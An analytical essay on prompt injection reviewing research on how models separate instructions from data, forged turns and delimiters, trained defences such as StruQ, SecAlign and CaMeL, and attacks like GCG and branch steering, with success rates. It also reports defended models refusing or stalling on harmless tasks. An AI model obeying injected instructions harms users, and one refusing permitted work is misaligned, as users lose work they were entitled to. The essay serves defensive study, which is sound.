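They first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which GPT-OSS-20B had written out its reasoning before each answer. With the correct tags, the reasoning text scored 85% on average for the reasoning role, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning text still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning text scored 85% for the reasoning role and 2% for the user role.

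The next test was closer to an injected email. Ye and colleagues moved the users' text in 200 real conversations into tool tags and measured four models. The text still scored 76% to 88% for the user role and never more than 20% for the tool role. For the system role, position in the prompt mattered more than the tags. The system-role score fell steadily for later tokens, and adding genuine system tags didn't restore it.

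The scores also predicted how often an agent followed an injected instruction. In 1,000 tests, an agent summarized a web page that contained one fixed instruction to send out a private file. Ye and colleagues varied the text around the instruction, which changed how strongly the probe classified the instruction as user text. The agent complied in 2% of cases in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. In a separate set of attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, restating the same arguments in ordinary prose cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

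Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal states, but these numbers support a narrower conclusion. A probe measures one pattern in those states, and the results show that tags and style both affect that pattern, with style often affecting it more. The model could still keep a more accurate record of the tags in a pattern the probe doesn't measure. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that models do retain something like this, since changing only the tokens, with the style held fixed, greatly changed Llama-3.1's behaviour.

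The link between Userness and compliance has a similar limitation. The surrounding text that made an instruction look more like the user's may also have made it more persuasive for other reasons. In an exploratory test, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a later study of internal signals, adapted probes of this kind to detect attacks on a Qwen and a Gemma model. They scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which gives a rough idea of how far such probes can be trusted.

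Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a more careful version of the finding, that models learn the style of each role's text "and not just the tags". This version better fits the other experimental results, including the earlier finding by Edelman and colleagues that models use reserved tokens, style and look-alike text together.

Ye and colleagues usefully distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It might recognize that an instruction came from a web page and ignore it for that reason, however it is worded. Or it might recognize the wording from attacks it saw in training, which fails when someone finds new wording. In a longer write-up, they say that the leading closed models can now mostly resist imitations of their own reasoning. But the models seem to do this by noticing that the text doesn't sound like them. If so, they are still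 using style to decide who wrote the text, just more accurately.

### Misplacing the boundary or obeying across it

Whether "parser differential" is the right name depends on where the disagreement occurs. If an email contains a forged turn and the tokenizer converts the forged marks into reserved tokens, the model receives a sequence that actually contains another turn. A model that acts on that turn has parsed its input correctly under the template's rules. The disagreement is between the assembler, which treated the whole email as one message, and the tokenizer, which ended the message early. Both are ordinary programs, so this is a parser differential in the strict sense, and programmers can remove it without changing the model.

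Under the template's rules, the same marks do not begin a new turn when they arrive as ordinary tokens. Llama-3.1 still followed the instruction in 50.0% of cases when a forged turn came before it, even though the system message had identified the user message as data. Without the forged turn, the rate was 4.1%. The forged turn therefore raised the rate by about 46 percentage points, and here the model departed from the template's rules.

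It seems fair to call that a differential too, but a looser one. A web server with a parsing bug ends a request in the same wrong place every time, whereas a model follows the same kind of forgery only some of the time, and the rate changes when the system message has an extra sentence or reasoning is switched off. Researchers therefore can't write down a fixed function *D* and compare it with the assembler's. They can only estimate how often the model behaves as though the boundary had moved.

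Even that estimate needs care, because a forged turn may work without changing where the model places the boundary. It usually suggests that the original task is finished, so a model could treat a new instruction as the next task even when it correctly identifies the source. Willison's second panda poem worked this way without a forged delimiter.

A model can also place the boundary correctly and still obey instructions inside it. Yang and colleagues' warning is good evidence of this, because it all but stopped the bare instruction from working on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4-31B without changing the user message or the marks around it. To follow a rule about the user message, a model has to identify roughly which text belongs to it. So these two models could presumably find the boundary without the warning, but nobody had told them that it separated data from instructions.

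GPT-OSS-20B followed the bare instruction in 99.0% of cases despite the warning. It may have misidentified which text the warning covered, or it may have identified the text correctly and followed the instruction anyway. Ye and colleagues note that outputs alone can't distinguish these explanations, which is why they built probes. Choi and colleagues' questions about JSON data come closer to isolating a misplaced boundary, because the model only had to identify who wrote something, not follow an instruction.

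The warning was also incomplete, because it referred to "the user message" as if there were only one, and a forged turn creates a second. A literal reader would have treated the second message as data too, but Llama-3.1 obeyed the forged message in 98.3% of cases. This was partly a failure to apply the rule, but the rule also didn't specify how to treat a second message, much as a loosely written protocol lets two servers disagree.

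Ye and colleagues argue that a model obeys an instruction in untrusted content when it mistakes it for the user's, so it should rarely obey one if it has placed the boundary correctly. The 2% rate in their lowest group fits this. But their agent's task was only to summarize, so it never had a good reason to follow instructions in a web page. Suppose a user tells an email assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in a message, and an attacker has written part of that message. The assistant can attribute every sentence to the right message and still do harm by carrying out the attacker's request. Poll would call this a forwarding flaw, and more accurate parsing doesn't prevent it.

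### The case against the SQL comparison

Prompt injection broadly resembles SQL injection, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre acknowledges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes him describing SQL injection as one example of a recurring problem, in which a system mishandles data and instructions and executes an attacker's data. Another example is cross-site scripting, in which a stranger's text runs as code in someone else's browser.

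Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but David C argues that language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query, because current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" within a prompt. A developer who expects such a boundary may stop looking for other protection after adding delimiters.

The experiments support that choice of words, but not the stronger claim, common in summaries of the argument, that models can't tell instructions from data. Llama-3.1 clearly can to some degree, since one sentence of explanation almost entirely stopped it from following plain injected instructions. But with that sentence still in place, it complied half the time when the injection imitated a few marks using ordinary tokens. A parameterised query, by contrast, enforces the separation, so no spelling of a customer's name can turn it into a different command.

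David C's alternative draws on an older idea from computer security, the *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing privileges the attacker lacks. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, developers should treat language models as "confusable deputies" and design their systems to limit what a compromised output can do. A practical advantage of this approach is that developers don't need to know why the model failed. An assistant that pays a false invoice causes the same loss whether it mistook the email for the user's request or correctly identified the sender and paid anyway.

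## Training models to respect the boundary

David C's advice takes the model's weaknesses as given, but developers can also try to train them away. If the tokenizer never turns an email's characters into reserved tokens, the model receives an accurate record of where the email ends. Developers then have to train the model to use that record by following their instructions and treating any instructions in the email as material to work on.

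Researchers usually assume that the record is accurate. *SecPO* (2026), a training method, assumes that untrusted text can imitate delimiters but can't escape its own message. Yang and colleagues audited 256 tokenizers and found that none guarantees, in its default settings, that untrusted text will stay inside its message, so a developer has to repair the tokenizer before relying on the training.

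### Planting instructions in the data

Ordinary instruction training teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. For StruQ, Chen and colleagues started with versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B that hadn't yet had this training, and changed the training examples. Each example has an instruction, usually some data, and a correct response. They left half unchanged. In about a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the rest, they also put a fake response and fake delimiters before the added instruction. The correct response always answered the original instruction.

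The planted instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model couldn't tell them apart by style and had to use their location. BIPIA, an earlier trained defence, took its planted instructions from a different source. When Chen and colleagues tested it, one kind of attack succeeded 5% of the time on BIPIA's own test set but 54% of the time on theirs. They suspect that BIPIA's model had partly learned to ignore a type of instruction rather than instructions in a particular part of the prompt.

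These are StruQ's attack success rates, including its filter. GCG, like TAP, is an automated method of writing attacks:

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most successful hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The training had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. It also made the models much less likely to mistake imitation delimiters for real ones. Attacks using imitations that the filter let through, such as headings with a typo or different capitals, succeeded 61% to 93% of the time against the undefended models and at most 1% of the time after training.

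The training seems to have mattered more than the kind of delimiter. With the filter in place, models trained with ordinary text delimiters resisted forged boundaries as well as models trained with reserved tokens. Chen and colleagues also tried teaching Llama to reject any prompt whose delimiters were wrong, without planting instructions in the data. Learning to recognize the right delimiters didn't teach the model what they were for, and the strongest hand-written attack in that comparison succeeded in 70% of cases, up from 41% with no defence.

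### Which rule does the model learn?

*SecAlign* (2024) introduced a method that also shows the model the wrong answer. For each prompt *x* with a planted instruction, there is a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub>, which answers the developer, and a rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>, which answers the planted instruction. Training minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)] ).

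Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The quantity falls as training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

This worked well in small tests, but when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the model's completion rate on AgentDojo's harmless tasks fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In one example, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and a model trained with planted instructions only at the end of the data gave an empty reply.

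SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, making it the last instruction in the prompt. The examples were therefore equally consistent with the rules "ignore instructions in the data" and "ignore the last instruction". When the agent started work, the last instruction was the user's request. The assembler had marked the boundary correctly, but the model had learned to identify untrusted instructions by their position in the prompt.

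Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also uses the original model's own answers as the training responses, so that the model doesn't also have to learn another model's style. When both versions used those answers, varying the position of the planted instructions raised the completion rate on harmless tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. The attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. Part of the improvement in completion rate came from the model no longer repeating or omitting tool calls, which Chen and colleagues couldn't fully explain.

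Two further tests covered cases missing from the training examples. In the first, each of 11,000 news articles had between two and ten injections scattered through it, and the attack success rate was 52.9% for the undefended model and 0.0% for Meta-SecAlign. In the second, the models had to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands. The undefended model did this correctly 19.8% of the time, and Meta-SecAlign 78.9%. The second test matters because the preferred responses in training answer as if the planted instruction weren't there, so a model could learn to skip commands in an email even when the user wants the email translated.

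### When the email contains a step the user needs

An agent sometimes has to act on what it reads. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to change a password without further help. The website sends a verification code, and the original model retrieves it and completes the change. A model trained to resist injections instead stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers found this kind of failure with both ordinary fine-tuning and SecAlign++, their name for the Meta-SecAlign method.

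The RAISED method uses a frozen copy of the model to invent small tool-use tasks, solve them and write injections for the tool results. Many of the tasks require the agent to follow a step that appears in a tool result. A second copy then learns to match the next-token probabilities that the frozen copy produced without the injection, whether or not the second copy's input contains it. The aim is for the trained model to behave under attack as the original did when there was no attack.

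| Model | Training | AgentDojo, harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn, attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | None | 48.5% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
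| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |

On Gemma, RAISED matched the protection of SecAlign++ and kept nearly all of Gemma's original usefulness. The table includes no adaptive attacks, so it doesn't show how well RAISED would resist them.

RAISED also trains the model to judge which content serves the user's request, rather than to respect a boundary, because the verification code and the injection both arrive in tool results.

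### Ranking the roles

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) started from a similar problem, though one that concerned users and developers more than tool results. They gave system messages the highest priority, then user messages, then tool results. A model should follow a lower-priority instruction if it fits the higher ones. For example, if a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, it should agree to speak Spanish but not to give gardening advice.

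They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, spread the parts over different roles, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, so this version of the hierarchy made no exception for the verification code.

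Wallace and colleagues improved robustness by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI later used the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, according to Chen and colleagues' StruQ paper. Later outside tests of commercial models also measure any other protections their makers have added, so they can't isolate the hierarchy's effect. For *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues put injections in tool results, where these models should give instructions the least weight. Among the benchmarks they used, SEP adds an unrelated instruction to a piece of text, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo inject instructions for an agent to do something harmful.

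| Model | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 22.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 almost never carried out a harmful instruction from a tool result, but followed an unrelated one about half the time. If it ignored all instructions in tool results, both rates should be low. It seems to consider what an instruction asks for as well as where it appears. That may be reasonable for an assistant, since obeying a harmless request seldom hurts anyone, but it means that a low score on AgentDojo isn't evidence that the model respects the boundary.

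*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and penalizes violations more heavily when they affect a higher level. More levels make correct labelling more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text in a privileged role more influence, so the model becomes more likely to follow instructions in an email mistakenly given that role, even though the training was meant to prevent this.

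### Attacks that adapt, or that stay close to the task

Meta-SecAlign resists GCG better than its predecessor, SecAlign, but not well. On one set of tasks, GCG's success rate was 98.1% against the undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 87.0%, 28.8% and 20.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection "is not solved", adding that their model remains vulnerable to the search-based attacks of Nasr and colleagues and to attacks that other models learn to write by trial and error.

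GCG needs access to the model's internals, which the sender of an email rarely has for a commercial model. But anyone can download Meta-SecAlign, so an attacker could prepare the email on a private copy.

A second weakness is that models may follow injections closely related in meaning to the developer's instruction, which an attacker can write without any search. When Chen and colleagues used TAP against StruQ, 68% of the attacks it produced were of this kind. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such attacks in *On Task, Off Track*. Suppose a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. Their benchmark tests whether an injection can make the model write the wrong time or add the organizer's private phone number, whereas most benchmarks test whether it can make the model abandon the announcement and do something unrelated.

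They gave each attack three attempts, with instructions fixed in advance and identical for every model. These are some of the results on language tasks, such as answering questions from a document:

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
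| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |

Meta-SecAlign was trained on planted instructions taken from randomly chosen examples, so they nearly always asked for something unrelated to the genuine task. The model could therefore fit its training examples by learning to ignore all instructions in the data, or only those that change the subject. The results suggest that it learned the second rule to a considerable degree.

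Some attacks may have succeeded because the model treated the inserted text as information, rather than as an instruction. A model that answers questions from a document has to rely on what the document says. An attacker who can insert an instruction to state a wrong fact could insert the wrong fact itself, and a model that placed the boundary perfectly might still repeat it. Gong and colleagues checked whether the model's answer contained the intended error, which doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Requests to reveal a phone number or take an extra action are clearer cases of following instructions, and for Meta-SecAlign the harmful attacks still succeeded more than five times as often as the unrelated ones.

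### Training the marks and leaving the model alone

Retraining a whole model is expensive and can damage other abilities. In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) froze the model and trained only the vectors for four delimiter tokens, which mark the start and end of the instruction and of the data. Training adjusts these vectors until the model follows the instruction and ignores what attackers plant in the data.

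The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one set of tasks, the strongest of three standard attacks succeeded in 55% to 94% of cases without a defence and in none with the learned delimiters. On SEP, the success rate fell from 74–87% to about 2%. The defence was weaker on a smaller security benchmark, where 1.8% to 12.7% of attacks still succeeded. Answers to ordinary requests stayed about as good as before.

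Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on Llama-3.1-8B with the four trained tokens in different places. With all four at the beginning of the prompt, 33.8% of the SEP attacks succeeded, compared with 3.4% when the tokens were at the boundaries. The model therefore uses the vectors to tell one region from another and doesn't just become more cautious overall.

The test with forged delimiters is less convincing. Five kinds of forgery succeeded in at most 0.48% of cases, but Zhao and colleagues had used the same five in training. They didn't report results for attacks that search for a weakness, such as GCG. They explain the low success rate by saying that forged delimiters lack the meaning the model learned for the real ones. That holds if the forged characters are encoded as ordinary tokens. If the tokenizer converts them into the trained tokens, they get the same vectors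 as the real delimiters, so this defence needs nameless tokenization or something equivalent as much as any other.

### Labels beside the text

All the marks so far occupy a place in the sequence, and the model has to remember which mark came last. Another group of designs attaches a label to every token. The assembler sends the model two parallel lists, one with the token numbers and one with the source of each token:

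| Token | Summarize | this | Ignore | the | user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | developer | developer | email | email | email |

The sender of the email can influence only the first list, because the assembler fills in the second from its own record of where each piece of text came from. If the email contains an exact copy of a closing mark, the copy gets the label "email" like the text around it. llama.cpp's template engine already keeps such labels until tokenization, and these designs also pass them into the model.

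*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by adding a learned vector for the source to the vector for the token. If *x* is a token number and *h* is its source, numbered from 0 to 3, the model receives

*E*<sup>Tok</sup>[*x*] + *E*<sup>Seg</sup>[*h*],

where *E*<sup>Tok</sup> is the usual table of token vectors and *E*<sup>Seg</sup> is a small table with one vector for each source.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. It divides the numbers in each data token's vector into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, but the model needs further training to interpret the rotated vectors. Zverev and colleagues trained it on ordinary instruction examples, with no planted attacks, to measure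 the effect of the rotation alone.

For comparison, they gave the same training to standard models with special tokens around the instruction and the data, and a prompt that explained which was which. ASIDE improved the models' scores for separating instructions from data by 12 to 44 percentage points. Average success rates for injections fell as follows:

| Test | Special tokens and explanation | ASIDE |
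| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar kinds of prompt | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar kinds of prompt | 45% | 36% |

The segment vectors from the 2024 paper were at most a couple of points better than the special tokens in these tests. Zverev and colleagues found that the two kinds of text were less distinct in the models' later layers when the label was an added vector than when it was a rotation. Gong and colleagues' survey of defences describes a later design by Kariyappa and Suh that adds the label again at every layer.

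An attacker can't forge ASIDE's label, which reaches the model with every token, yet more than a quarter of the injections in the StruQ tests still succeeded. The models may have lost the label, or retained it and followed the injected instruction anyway. Ordinary instruction examples also don't include commands in the data that the model should ignore. StruQ's training examples do, so combining ASIDE with StruQ's training seems an obvious next step.

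Giving instructions and data incompatible sets of tokens would have a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues credit this design to Cefalu and colleagues (2024). If the encoder for emails can produce only data tokens, the source of every token is clear from the token itself. Nameless tokenization guarantees this only for reserved tokens. However, separate token sets require the model to learn each word twice. Zverev and colleagues considered learning a second vector for every token but rejected the idea because it would double the size of the token table and require a huge amount of text with labelled sources.

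### Is perfect separation impossible?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can make a standard model perfectly safe from prompt injection. Their first step concerns an observer who sees some quantity *Z* from inside the model, such as the vector for one token, and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

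½(1 − TV(*P*, *Q*)),

where *P* is the distribution of *Z* for trusted text and *Q* is its distribution for untrusted text. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible value, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value in common.

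Suppose a trusted token is "please" or "the", with probability ½ each, and an untrusted token is "the" or "invoice", also with probability ½ each. The differences in probability for "please", "the" and "invoice" are ½, 0 and ½, so TV is ½ and the lowest error rate is ¼. The observer is always right about "please" and "invoice" and has to guess about "the".

A standard model gives most words, such as "the", the same vector wherever they appear. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is therefore less than 1 for single tokens, so the error rate can't be zero.

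That is correct, but it shows very little, because nobody has to judge a token in isolation. If the email can't produce the marks around it, a simple scanner can identify the source of every token without error, much as Edelman and colleagues described:

```
source = developer
for each token in the prompt
    if it is the opening mark, source = stranger
    otherwise, if it is the closing mark, source = developer
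    otherwise, label the token with source
```

The scanner also gets the same number for "the" every time, but it can tell the developer's text from the stranger's because it stores the last mark it read. In the formula, if *Z* is the token together with the scanner's memory, "the" from the developer and "the" from the stranger are different values. The two distributions no longer overlap, so TV is 1 and the error rate is zero.

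Pant and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that delimiters can be forged, because they belong to the vocabulary and an attacker can include them in the input. Their definition of untrusted content does allow any sequence of tokens. But nameless tokenization prevents an email from producing the reserved tokens, and it doesn't change the model, so whether delimiters can be forged depends on the software around the model.

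The argument therefore depends on the model's deeper internal states. Pant and colleagues assume that these states also overlap for trusted and untrusted text, at the points that determine whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool. They defend this by saying that a model with fully separate states couldn't process a user's input in the same space as its instructions. That doesn't follow, because a model could use one number in each state to record the source and share all the others.

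Their evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the model's internal states over each of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages, then compared the two groups using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The groups were most distinct at layer 8 and less so near the end. This result can't establish that the groups overlap, because two sets with no states in common can still score low if they lie close together. The assumption may well be true of present models, and the probe results of Ye and colleagues fit it, but it's an empirical claim about particular models and not a consequence of sharing one table of token vectors.

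An attacker can express the same request in endless ways, with different wording, languages or encodings, and training covers only a finite number of them. Even if a standard model handles all of those correctly, nothing in it guarantees that it will handle the rest the same way.

This part of the argument is sound, and the two shortcuts in SecAlign's and Meta-SecAlign's training illustrate it well, but it shows only that training doesn't provide a guarantee. In the proof of their main theorem, Pant and colleagues go from "the defence cannot guarantee" the right behaviour on an untested input to the claim that the behaviour is wrong there. But a model could have learned the right rule from a finite number of examples, even though the examples alone couldn't prove that it had. Proving that would take another kind of evidence, such as a proof about the network itself.

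The property they prove unattainable, *semantic-faithful control*, also isn't quite the same as the absence of prompt injection. It requires a model to make the same decisions about refusals and tool calls for any two untrusted inputs with the same meaning. An assistant that summarizes plain emails but declines those in base64 violates this requirement, although no attacker has gained anything. An assistant that forwards the user's mail whenever an email contains a request to do so, in any wording, satisfies it, even though an attacker can easily exploit that behavior. So even a flawless proof about this property would need a further step to support a conclusion about prompt injection.

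Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of architecture from the theorem. The first processes instructions and untrusted text in separate networks that exchange information only through a restricted interface. The second sets fixed limits on which parts of the prompt the model can combine, so that untrusted tokens can't influence certain computations. The third uses a program outside the model to decide which actions to allow. They would also accept a source label that persists through every layer, and they cite ASIDE as an early example.

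ASIDE only partly fits that description. It fixes each token's label at the input, but nothing requires later layers to preserve the label or act on it. Its results also show that a model can have the architectural separation Pant and colleagues call for and still follow instructions in the data.

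## Enforcing the boundary outside the model

Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem any system where a program outside the model controls which actions are allowed. Such a system works much like a parameterised query, where the database fixes the command's structure before receiving the customer's name. An assistant can fix its plan before any model reads the email, store the email as a value, and use ordinary code to restrict what that value may affect. A model may still misjudge where the email ends, but it can't act on the mistake directly.

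### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can use tools, for example to send mail, but never reads untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted content but has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. An ordinary program, the *controller*, passes messages between them.

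Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it, without showing the privileged model the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

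The privileged model handles two variable names and never receives any of the email's text. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write text.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The email's author can still influence what the user reads, for example by getting the quarantined model to output a request to paste private data into a website.

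*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

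### Following an email through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a label to every value. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

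```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow", body="See you there.")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and keeps two labels with each value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe these labels in *CaMeLoT*, which extends CaMeL.

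| Step | Which model reads the email | Origin of the result | What the interpreter checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the program | Neither | The user's request | That the program uses only the permitted parts of Python |
| Fetch the email | Neither | The email, so untrusted | Nothing, because the policy always allows this |
| Find the address | The quarantined model | The email, so untrusted | That the reply has the form of an email address |
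| Send the reminder | Neither | – | That the policy allows this recipient |

A *policy* is a short function that the interpreter runs before a tool call. It receives the call's arguments with their labels and allows or denies the call. For example, one of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. In Willison's example, the policy requires a trusted email recipient. The interpreter sends the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise it can ask the user.

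The other label protects private data. If the program copied details from a calendar entry into the reminder, a policy could check that Bob was allowed to read that entry.

If an attacker's email gives a false address for Bob, the interpreter stops at the last line. It also stops there if Bob has really changed his address, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. Poll traces this use of labels to Denning's work on information flow in the 1970s.

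### Narrow answers and false ones

Willison's two-model pattern allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the reply exactly matches one of them and pass it to the privileged model. This applies LangSec's "full recognition before processing" to a model's output. The language of valid replies is a short list, which a very simple recognizer can check completely. Poll similarly describes parameterised queries as a way to reduce the expressive power of the interface to the database.

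The number of valid answers limits what an attacker can communicate. A hostile email can at most pick one item from a list of *n*, which conveys log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. That is one bit for a yes or no and three bits for a list of eight. Neither leaves room for a sentence, so no injected instruction can get through. A false answer can still do harm:

| Type of answer | Number of valid answers | What a false one could do |
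| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | Mark a phishing email as safe |
| One of eight folders | 8 | File an invoice where the user won't look |
| A date in 2027 | 365 | Delay a payment |
| An email address | Practically unlimited | Send a reply to a stranger |
| Free text | Practically unlimited | Mislead the user, or instruct another model |

In an example from *TraceGrant* (2026), a user asked for a meeting at 10:00, or at 16:00 if 10:00 was taken. The calendar result showed that 10:00 was taken, but it also contained an injected instruction to send data and delete email. The agent booked 16:00 and did nothing else. The untrusted calendar data could determine which of the two user-approved times the agent booked, but it couldn't add an action. If an attacker had faked the 10:00 conflict, the only effect would have been to move the meeting to 16:00.

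A plan with more branches gives attackers more possible actions to exploit. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for whatever might appear there. Their plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks. Someone who controls part of a web page can make the quarantined model report something false and so send the program down a harmful branch, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site, even though every action was in the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking a second model to confirm, but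 found attacks that got past both checks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) uses approved maps of websites to distinguish permitted from forbidden operations on the same site. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free text inside a permitted request.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define CaMeL's central guarantee in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* as *control-flow integrity*. It means that the agent follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Let *P* be the program written for a request, and let *T*(*P*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls that *P* could make. If *c* is the sequence the agent actually makes, then

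*c* ∈ *T*(*P*), whatever the emails contain.

An email can influence which sequence in *T*(*P*) the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. With policies switched on, each call in the sequence must also satisfy its policy.

The guarantee holds however an attack is worded, because it doesn't depend on how well a model reads delimiters. It does require that the user's request contain no untrusted text, an assumption that fails if someone pastes an email into it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in this first prompt among CaMeL's main weaknesses. The tool descriptions must also be trustworthy, the quarantined model must have no tools, and the interpreter must never lose a label. The second condition is useful only if the policies forbid the calls that would harm the user.

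Even if all of this holds, CaMeL could still show the user a misleading summary of the phishing emails that Barracuda analyzed, although it would carry out its plan correctly.

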